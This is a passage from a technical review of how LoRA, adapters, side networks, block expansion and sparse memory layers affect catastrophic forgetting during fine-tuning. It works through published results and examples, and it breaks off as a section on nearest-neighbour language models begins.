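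### Frozen weights, changed answers

After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W and store the sum as a single matrix. The merged model gives the same answers as before the merge and runs as fast as the original model, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rate Matters*. So while a LoRA is active, it is equivalent to a direct weight update, but the user can remove it as long as the added matrices are stored separately.

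A layer with two inputs, two outputs and a rank-1 update shows why the change affects old tasks. Suppose α/r is 1 and training has produced A = (0.6, 0.8) and the column vector B = (0, 0.5).

| Input x | Ax | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), from the new task | 1 | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0), from an old task | 0.6 | (0, 0.3) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | none |

The change leaves the 4,096-wide layer's output the same only when the input is at right angles to all eight rows of A, and real inputs almost never are.

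A low rank doesn't limit the size of the change either. Multiplying B by ten makes every change in the output ten times as large, but the rank stays at 1. The second-order account of forgetting therefore applies to LoRA as well. For a single layer, Liu and colleagues simplify it to

damage ∝ ½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where ΔW is the change to the matrix and the average runs over inputs from pretraining text. The damage depends on how strongly the change acts on old inputs, and a rank-8 change can act on them strongly.

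### Where the belief that LoRA forgets less comes from

The usual source is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model that was not yet an assistant, on either code or mathematics. For each subject, the paper tested both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on a much smaller set of questions with answers.

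They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their general score was the average of three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. These are the results in per cent after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining or four passes through the instruction data:

| Training | Full: new task | Full: general | Rank 256: new task | Rank 256: general | Rank 16: new task | Rank 16: general |
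|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 16.2 | 63.5 |
| Code, instructions | 47.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 61.8 | 20.2 | 61.6 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 61.6 |

Full fine-tuning on code lost much more general ability than LoRA did. With the instruction data, LoRA at rank 256 scored higher on both HumanEval and general ability. Full fine-tuning caught up on HumanEval after eight passes, at 49.7%, but by then its general score had fallen to 44.6%.

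The mathematics results favour full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, it learned far more than LoRA and ended with about the same general score. With the instruction data, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes, with a general score of 59.9%. LoRA at rank 256 had the same general score after four passes but scored only 62.5% on GSM8K. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seemed to offer the better trade-off on code and full fine-tuning the better one on mathematics.

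In these experiments, higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. Low ranks may have been too small to learn the task well, since the changes that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code had ranks 10 to 100 times those of a typical LoRA. A good low-rank solution could still exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find. However, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when successive tasks required changes in very different directions. The training signal there had an effective rank of about 1, so the extra capacity went unused. On real benchmarks, forgetting did vary somewhat with rank.

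The learning rates also weaken the case for a general rule. Biderman and colleagues list the same rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining on code. In their instruction-tuning searches, however, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The low rate probably limited both how much LoRA learned and how much it forgot in the first row of the table.

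In a run on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks, full fine-tuning had the highest general score after two passes, at 66.0%, against 64.9% to 65.3% for the LoRA models. After six passes it had the lowest, at 62.1%. Full fine-tuning produced its best model after two passes, so somebody who stopped there would have seen no advantage for LoRA.

### Intruder dimensions

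Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for differences in the weight matrices themselves. They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The pieces are ordered by their strength σ, from largest to smallest. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along its direction v, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along its direction u.

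An intruder dimension is a component of the fine-tuned matrix whose output direction resembles none of those in the original. To find intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed both matrices and compared each of the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned one with every output direction of the original. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted a direction as an intruder if its best match fell below a chosen threshold.

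A direction can have little similarity to any of 4,096 others that together span the whole space. If it is spread evenly over all of them, its similarity with each is only 1/64, or about 0.016.

LoRA models had many intruders among their strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. The models included Llama-2-7B checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues and versions of RoBERTa, a smaller model for classifying text. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a mathematics model with a rank of 2,048.

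Models with more intruder dimensions tended to forget more. The correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97 in one RoBERTa experiment with several learning rates, and 0.59 in the Llama models. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. When the scaling constant α was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, the models did equally well on the new task but forgot more.

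To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B mathematics model of rank 256, cutting it to 30% of its strength reduced the forgetting caused by fine-tuning by 33.3% and accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, cutting the intruders to 70% reduced forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of accuracy. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

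This is good evidence of cause and effect, though about two thirds of the forgetting remained in both examples. Some of what remained may come from weaker intruders, and some from changes that the test doesn't detect.

*VeFA* (2025) objects to the use of cosine similarity because fine-tuning can reorder the pieces without destroying any knowledge, and the first piece would then no longer match the original first piece. This objection applies to comparisons made position by position. The counting procedure above compares each direction with all the original ones, so reordering alone would not produce an intruder.

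If strong new directions do the damage, limiting their strength should help. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its predictions were within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers. Limiting the strength of each layer's update based on that prediction cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, cap the strength of each added piece during training. They base the cap on the strengths already present in the original matrix, and report better learning as well as less forgetting.

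### Comparing the methods at more than one learning rate

Liu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, using four learning rates for each method. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used, and evaluated checkpoints during each run, which gave them a full trade-off curve for each method. They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with LoRA ranks from 4 to 128.

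Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimizer used to pretrain Llama-2, gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. On GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that forgot less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally forgot less than lower ones at a given level of learning, so limiting the rank more tightly did not help retention.

Liu and colleagues also reproduced the 2024 pattern from their own Llama runs. When they kept only the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. When they used smaller rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. They attribute the 2024 result to the study's use of one rate per method, chosen for learning. Full fine-tuning can also trade some learning for retention by using a lower rate.

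The optimizer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned with a different one, LionW, but Lion belongs to the same family as AdamW under the later paper's theory.

This is a strong result for mathematics, but full fine-tuning already did better there in the 2024 tables. LoRA's large advantage was on code, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on Llama-2-7B. They list LoRA learning rates only for mathematics. A lower learning rate might close the gap on code as well, but at rank 256, LoRA kept a general score about 18 points higher than full fine-tuning did at the same HumanEval score.

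In a smaller experiment, LoRA also didn't reduce forgetting when it learned about as much as full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) describes knowledge training on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On medical questions, LoRA learned 27.4% and forgot 50.4%, while full fine-tuning learned 27.1% and forgot 46.5%. Results on three other question sets were similarly close. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA on six classification tasks when both methods reached equal accuracy. LoRA's advantage therefore can't come only from learning less, but it doesn't appear reliably.

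Poor tuning can also make LoRA look less effective at learning a task than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared learning rates fixed in advance with the best ones found afterwards, using a test on classifying unsafe prompts. Using the preset rate instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. An undertrained LoRA also changes the model less, so poor tuning can make LoRA look better at retention.

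### Learning several tasks in a row

This problem affects what looks like the most striking recent evidence for LoRA. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, an older model for classifying text, on four tasks one after another: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Pandey measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the first three tasks between the end of each task's training and the end of the sequence.

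| | Average forgetting | Final accuracy on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 | 64.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.6 | 59.5 |

Full fine-tuning caused over 30 times as much forgetting as LoRA, but its final average accuracy was still 5 points higher. We can use the two columns to estimate how well each model first learned the tasks. Forgetting could affect only three of the four tasks, so the average accuracy just after training on each task was about 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4% for full fine-tuning, but only 60.0% for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer would score roughly 60% across these four tasks, so the LoRA model may have learned very little that it could forget.

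The training settings make this likely. Pandey used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods and added LoRA to only two kinds of matrix in each layer. The AI company Thinking Machines says in its *lora primer* that LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and that people often keep the old rate by mistake. It also recommends adding LoRA to all the weight matrices. A repeat of the experiment with RoBERTa used the same settings and showed the same pattern. Forgetting was 1.7 points with LoRA and 24.2 with full fine-tuning, and final accuracy was 59.3% and 64.8% respectively.

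Pandey also froze different shares of the model without LoRA, and found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. He concludes that LoRA helps mainly because it keeps the backbone frozen, and that the low rank matters less. That is plausible, but freezing nearly all the parameters may also reduce forgetting by limiting how much the model learns.

Shuttleworth and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. Their LoRA models matched full fine-tuning on the first task, so they had as much performance to lose. After each task, the researchers merged the LoRA into the weights and started a new one. At every rank, LoRA then lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated in the merged weights.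 Keeping a separate LoRA for each task avoids this accumulation but requires a way to choose which one to use.

### LaLoRA: a penalty on sensitive changes

Plain LoRA has no term in its loss that protects old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds one with a method called LaLoRA. It estimates how much each LoRA weight matters to the old abilities, then penalizes changes to the important ones.

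The estimate needs examples of what the model should keep. Pretraining data is rarely public, so Sliwa and colleagues use one small batch from each of three common-sense datasets. At the start of training, they calculate how sensitive the log-probability of the correct answers is to each LoRA weight θᵢ, square that number and add up the results:

Fᵢ = Σ (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

This is a diagonal version of the Fisher matrix, which ignores interactions between weights. Training then minimises

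loss = SFT loss + (s/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the starting value of the weight and s sets the strength of the penalty. Take two weights with importances of 100 and 1. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5s to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005s. If both would help equally with the new task, training will mostly move the second.

Because B starts at zero, small changes to A initially have no effect on the output. Every entry in A therefore has zero importance, and this simple form of the penalty applies directly only to B. It still limits A indirectly, since keeping an entry of B near zero reduces how much A can affect the output through that entry.

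Sliwa and colleagues tested LaLoRA on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on GSM8K, with a LoRA rank of 16. They compared it with a plain penalty that treats all LoRA weights as equally important, and with two earlier methods, MIGU and MiLoRA. MIGU updates only the weights that produce large outputs, and MiLoRA starts training from the weakest pieces of the original matrix. The table shows LaLoRA and the plain penalty at two settings each, one chosen for retention and one that gives more weight to learning.

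| Method | General score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Plain penalty, for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Plain penalty, for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU, for retention | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |

LaLoRA kept 4 more points of general ability than plain LoRA and lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, which is within the variation between runs. With a weaker penalty, the plain version without importance estimates did almost as well, so most of the benefit there came from having any penalty at all. The importance estimates mattered more with a strong penalty, when the plain version lost 6.4 points on GSM8K. More complex estimates that included interactions between weights did not improve the results further.

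The general score comes from the same three datasets that supplied the importance estimates, so it probably overstates LaLoRA's benefit. Estimates from a single dataset still reduced forgetting on all three, so the protection spreads to some extent. But all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science, and the model was not an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether LaLoRA would preserve instruction following. The main comparison also tests only one setting of plain LoRA. A lower learning rate might have recovered some of the 4 points without any penalty.

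### Tuned variants of LoRA perform alike

Researchers have proposed dozens of other changes to LoRA and often report large gains. Lee and colleagues found that, of 64 papers on such variants, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then retested nine variants against plain LoRA, searching widely over settings for each. The models had between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, common sense, code and instruction following. Once the learning rates were tuned, the best scores of all the methods were within 1 to 2 percentage points of each other. On the smallest model, the ten methods differed by at most 0.84 points on mathematics. The best learning rate for one variant, PiSSA, differed from LoRA's by a factor of ten, so a test at a single rate could have made either look much better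 than the other.

Lee and colleagues measured performance only on the new task, so a variant could still differ in how much it forgets. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) measured forgetting for LoRA and five alternatives. LoRA forgot least on average in 9 of 12 settings. It forgot most in one, a small-capacity Qwen setting in which the selected LoRA run had an unusually high learning rate.

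## Trained modules inserted inside a frozen network

LoRA adds its changes to the existing weight matrices. A developer can also insert new trained layers among the frozen ones, or run a small trained network beside them. The original weights don't change, but a frozen layer's output still changes if its input does. How much general ability the model keeps depends largely on how strongly the added module acts on unrelated inputs. Sparse memory fine-tuning, proposed in October 2025, is designed so that the module rarely acts on those inputs.

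### Bottleneck adapters

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted a small trained module, the bottleneck adapter, after each of these parts in every layer of BERT. It computes

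output = h + W_up σ(W_down h)

W_down shrinks h to a much shorter list of numbers. The function σ is nonlinear, and a common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. W_up expands the result to the original length, and the adapter adds it to h and passes the sum on through the frozen network. In the larger version of BERT, h has 1,024 numbers, and an adapter that shrinks it to 64 has 132,160 trained parameters. Two adapters in each of the 24 layers add about 2% to the model's size.

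Training starts with very small random numbers in both matrices, so the second term is close to zero and the model behaves almost exactly like the original. When Houlsby and colleagues started with larger numbers, the results got worse. They trained the adapters, a final classification layer, and new layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the hidden states and replace a few of the original model's numbers.

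On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapters scored 80.0 on average and full fine-tuning scored 80.4. Removing the adapters from any one layer of a trained model lowered performance by at most 2%, but removing all of them cut accuracy on one test to 37%, the score for always giving the most common answer.

Houlsby and colleagues write that a frozen model with added adapters has "perfect memory of previous tasks". This is true in the sense that each task has its own adapters, and switching back to an old set restores the old behaviour. They did not test how a model with one task's adapters performs on other tasks.

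### How a frozen layer can give a different answer

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) states that adding h back in the adapter formula ensures that the original features are preserved. This is nearly true at the start of training, but afterwards the next layer receives only the sum, with no separate copy of h.

For example, a hidden state h = (h₁, h₂) might pass through a trained adapter with W_down = (1, −1), a ReLU, and the column W_up = (0, 1). The adapter adds h₁ − h₂ to the second number if that difference is positive, and otherwise adds nothing. A later frozen layer computes the score 2h₁ − 3h₂, and the model answers "yes" if the score is above zero.

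| Input | h | Adapter adds | New h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 3 | −3 |
| First old task | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| Second old task | (1, 2) | nothing | (1, 2) | −4 | −4 |

Training changed the new-task answer from "yes" to "no", as intended. It also changed the answer on the first old task, even though the weights 2 and −3 stayed fixed. The answer on the second old task stayed the same because the adapter added nothing there.

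Let h be the hidden state at the module, δ(h) what the module adds to it, and f all the frozen layers after the module. The model used to compute f(h) and now computes f(h + δ(h)). The two are equal if δ(h) is zero or if the change does not affect the later layers' output. Ordinary fine-tuning does not push δ(h) towards zero on unrelated inputs, because its loss includes only the new examples. An adapter with ReLU can add exactly zero, which LoRA hardly ever does, but with a bottleneck of 64, all 64 values entering the ReLU generally have to be zero or negative at once.

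### Knowledge in a parallel branch

A parallel branch takes the frozen network's hidden states as input but does not change them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) built such branches for RoBERTa in *K-Adapter*. Each branch takes hidden states from three depths of RoBERTa, processes them in its own small transformer layers, and produces a second hidden state for each token. This second state is concatenated with RoBERTa's final hidden state, and only the last, task-specific layer receives both.

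Wang and colleagues froze RoBERTa while they trained two added branches, one on facts from Wikipedia and the other on grammatical relations between words. With both branches, the score on a test of classifying the people and things named in a sentence rose from 76.2 to 77.6. A branch trained on neither kind of knowledge scored the same as plain RoBERTa, so the gain came from the added knowledge rather than the extra size. However, for each test they then fixed the branches and fine-tuned RoBERTa itself, so their results can't show whether the design protects other abilities.

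Zhang, Sax and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Tuning*, keep the two networks apart until the very end. A frozen base network B and a trained side network S both receive the input x, and the program blends their outputs:

R(x) = αB(x) + (1 − α)S(x)

The output comes entirely from the base network when α is 1 and entirely from the side network when α is 0. Zhang and colleagues gave every new task its own side network. In two long series of image tasks, the error on earlier tasks stayed flat, while it rose sharply for some methods that kept updating a single network. As with adapters, performance on earlier tasks is preserved only if each input goes through the correct side network.

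For language models, Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, found that blending only at the end hurt performance. In their ladder side-tuning, a side network typically one eighth as wide as the backbone receives the backbone's hidden state at each layer. A trained gate μ sets the mix:

input to side layer i = μᵢ × (backbone state, shrunk) + (1 − μᵢ) × (previous side state)

Ladder side-tuning expands the side network's last state to the backbone's full width and feeds it into the backbone's frozen output layer, which turns it into a prediction. The main benefit is that training uses less memory, because the method does not calculate gradients back through the backbone. It cut memory use by 69% compared with full fine-tuning, while adapters and LoRA cut it by 26%.

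In this design, the backbone's hidden states don't change, but every prediction comes from the side network. Keeping the hidden states the same therefore doesn't preserve the model's original answers, unless the program can also switch back to the backbone's own output.

### Block expansion

Block expansion makes the network deeper by adding blocks, each a complete transformer layer. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) expanded Llama-2-7B from 32 blocks to 40 by inserting a copy of every fourth block directly after it. In each copy, it set the last matrix of the attention part and of the feedforward part to zero. The copies therefore add nothing to the hidden state at first, and the expanded model starts out behaving identically to the original. It then froze the 32 old blocks and trained the eight new ones. The output of each new block goes into the next frozen block.

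The choice of which numbers to set to zero matters, because the new block must still be able to learn. An earlier method set the scale of the normalisation step to zero instead. In a Llama block, that also makes the scale's gradient zero, so the scale would never change.

The researchers trained the new blocks on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, and the average score on five general multiple-choice tests went from 58.3% to 58.6%. This is a good result for retention, but the training data also included scientific papers and web pages, which may have helped maintain general knowledge.

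General ability was preserved less well in a second experiment, which used 16.7 billion tokens of legal text. In the law test, the model has to identify which kinds of unfair term a sentence from a website's terms of service contains.

| Model | MMLU | Average of five general tests | Law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 46.9 | 58.3 | not given |
| Eight new blocks, spread out | 41.7 | 56.7 | 75.1 |
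| Eight new blocks, all at the top | 39.1 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Eight new blocks, all at the bottom | 23.1 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.1 | 55.0 | 70.6 |

With the new blocks spread through the network, the model lost 5.1 points on MMLU even though no original weight changed, compared with 5.7 points for full fine-tuning. *LLaMA Pro* concludes that all the expanded models effectively preserve general capabilities, which is reasonable for the average score but hard to accept for MMLU. LoRA preserved more than either method but learned less about law.

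The position of the new blocks made a large difference. Blocks at the bottom change the input to every frozen block, and with them the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Its law score collapsed too, so the training probably failed altogether, and the result isn't clear evidence of forgetting. Blocks at the top leave those inputs unchanged and affect only the output layer, but general ability was no better than with the blocks spread out, and the model learned much less law.

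Block expansion beat full fine-tuning on both the general average and the law test. The paper lists only one set of training settings for the law experiments, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is far higher than the rates that protected general abilities in full fine-tuning elsewhere, so the comparison may overstate block expansion's advantage.

The researchers also checked how often the model trained on code and mathematics departed from the original model on general questions. At 92.6% of positions, it chose the token that the original ranked first, which leaves about 15 departures in a 200-token answer. The original ranked most of those differing tokens second or third, but one different token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

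Freezing the old blocks doesn't remove the need for a low learning rate. Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues, in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried block expansion on a transformer that classifies images. After training on a new set of images, accuracy on the original set fell from 76.1% to 74.6% with three added blocks, 66.0% with LoRA and 25.2% with full fine-tuning. All three methods scored about 88% on the new images. But when the researchers raised the learning rate for block expansion from 0.005 to 0.05, accuracy on the original images fell by as much as 10%, while accuracy on the new ones hardly changed.

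### Memory layers

A memory layer is built so that most of it stays silent on any given input. It stores a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, and both are lists of numbers that training sets. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) uses millions of slots and puts the layer where a feedforward part would otherwise be. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. It turns the hidden state into a query q.
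2. It compares q with the keys and selects the k slots whose keys match best.
3. It converts the k match scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It outputs the weighted sum of the k values.

Suppose a table has four slots with match scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The layer gives the first value a weight of 0.73 and the second a weight of 0.27. Changing the values in the other two slots would not affect the output for this token.

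Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that builds each key from two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, the layer has a million keys but needs only about 2,000 comparisons to narrow the search to a few candidates.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 22-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of one million slots replaced the feedforward part of layer 12. For each token, the model does four lookups of 32 slots, so it reads at most 128 slots, or about 0.01% of the memory. The output then goes through the remaining ten layers.

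### Choosing which slots to change

Training every slot that the new examples read still caused forgetting. Some of those slots help with grammar or other general predictions, and unrelated text reads them too. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that are busy on the new examples but rarely used otherwise. They borrowed a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which ranks a word highly if it is common in one document and rare in the rest. For slot i, the score is

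score(i) = c(i) / C × log [ (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ]

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, and C is the total number of reads across all slots. N is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of ordinary web text as the background.

Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the reads in the current batch but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.05 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0. A second slot accounts for 1% of the reads but appears in nine background batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046, so training changes the second slot and leaves the first alone.

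Each step updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the experiment on single facts. The keys, the other layers and the rest of the table stay fixed, though every slot a token reads still contributes to the output.

Changing only a few slots would not be enough, so the ranking picks slots that ordinary text seldom reads. If lookups were spread evenly over the million slots, a token that reads 128 of them would hit one of 500 changed slots about 6% of the time, and a 100-token prompt would do so about six times. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by how often the current batch read them, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

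Using the new facts themselves as the background text led to more forgetting, because the ranking then had no information about which slots matter for other text. Even with web text as the background, the formula would not protect a slot that is rare in web text but important for a skill that web text hardly exercises.

The model reads overlapping sets of slots for different wordings of the same fact. Lin and colleagues found that all the training paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots. In three detailed examples, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. This overlap explains how such a small update can teach a fact in a form the model can use later.

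### Results on new facts

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, which tests general factual knowledge, and on GSM8K math problems.

The F1 score on NaturalQuestions, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. These are relative drops from low starting scores. An ordinary model that had barely trained scored 0.14 out of 1, so an 89% drop would be about 0.12.

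For GSM8K, the paper reports the loss on the solutions, where lower is better, instead of the share of problems solved. Its main results use the optimizer AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain gradient descent (SGD) for the memory. An additional table shows full fine-tuning and LoRA with SGD:

| Method, with SGD | New facts, F1 | NaturalQuestions, F1 | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method at its lowest learning rate | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
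| LoRA, best score on new facts | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, best score on new facts | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts and kept the GSM8K loss below 1.5. With AdamW, the other two methods also scored above 0.7 but caused much more forgetting than with SGD.

Lin and colleagues' comparison of sparse memory fine-tuning with full fine-tuning and LoRA is better than most, because they tried a range of settings for each method and plotted learning against forgetting. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned more at each level of forgetting, which was measured on a test of common sense. It also forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. In a second experiment, where the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, full fine-tuning and LoRA matched sparse memory fine-tuning on the new questions but again forgot more.

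However, the task favours a memory. Full fine-tuning handles learning isolated facts from batches of near-identical sentences very poorly, whereas key-value tables are best at looking up facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the same benefit for reasoning or coding. The model was also not an assistant, so the experiment could not test whether the method preserves instruction following.

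The memory also has to be there from the start, so Lin and colleagues pretrained the whole model with it. The resulting model was already better at recalling facts than the ordinary model used for the other two methods. Sparse memory fine-tuning then overwrites some of the memory's pretrained values, so in this form it is a very selective direct weight update. Restoring the original model requires a saved copy of the old values.

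### Adding a memory to an existing assistant

Most developers start from a finished model that has no memory layers. In two papers, four researchers at the University of Michigan have tried to add such layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the feedforward parts of three layers with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the memories on general conversations to repair it before teaching it anything new. Sparse updates then learned trivia questions quickly, while full fine-tuning learned less and raised the loss on GSM8K. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives its results only as curves and does not include LoRA as a comparison. It also gives two different figures for the amount of repair data, 10,000 and 20,000 samples.

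The second paper is more informative. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, compared replacing the feedforward part with keeping it and adding the memory's output:

output = feedforward(h) + α × memory(h)

The scale α starts at 0.01, so the memory has little effect at first. They trained the memories on 50,000 general assistant responses, then used sparse updates to teach the model 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question. They also tried a second way of ranking slots, based on KL divergence:

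score(i) = p(i) × log [ p(i) / q(i) ]

where p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and q(i) is its share in background text. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse.

| Method | MedMCQA, % | TriviaQA, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Added memory, KL ranking | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
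| Added memory, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Added memory, KL ranking, α trained on the task | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| Replacement memory, KL ranking | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The added memory with KL ranking gained 2.5 points on MedMCQA and stayed within about 1 point of the original model's score on TriviaQA. LoRA gained 4.6 points on MedMCQA but lost 6.3 on TriviaQA, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 but lost 9.3. With the original TF-IDF ranking and a fixed α, the memory learned almost nothing, so its excellent retention in that setup is weak evidence that the method prevents forgetting.

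Gupta and colleagues ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at one learning rate each, so we can't tell from the table which method has the better trade-off. The memory's gain of 2.5 points is 25 more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions.

When α could change during medical training, the model gained 0.9 points more on MedMCQA but lost 2.9 points more on TriviaQA than when α was fixed. This suggests that some of the retention came from limiting the memory's influence. The updates were also much less sparse than in the 2025 work. Each step changed 512 of the 16,384 slots in a layer, or about 3%, compared with 0.05%.

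The replacement version discards original weights, and its TriviaQA score fell by 7.7 points. The additive version keeps every original weight and adds about 52 million new ones, making the model 10.5% larger. Setting α to zero would restore the original assistant.

Even in the additive version, the model had already changed before medical training began. Training on general conversations had updated the whole memory, not just a few slots, and the memory's output was already feeding into later frozen layers. This may be why perplexity fell slightly even in the TF-IDF version, which learned almost no medicine. Gupta and colleagues did not separate the effect of this first stage from that of the sparse updates, and they did not test instruction following.

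## A separate memory model whose predictions are mixed with the frozen model's

Unlike LoRA or an inserted adapter, a parametric memory does not change the backbone's hidden states, because it affects only the final step, which averages the two models' next-token distributions. How much the answers change depends on the mixing weight λ. In the best-known design, Memory Decoder, the memory is a small network that imitates a 2019 method for searching stored text.

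### The nearest-neighbour language model

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal et al., 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which lets a finished model use new text without any further training. A program runs the model once over the text and stores, for every position, the hidden state the model computed from the preceding words and the token that came next. The datastore for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has 103 million entries.

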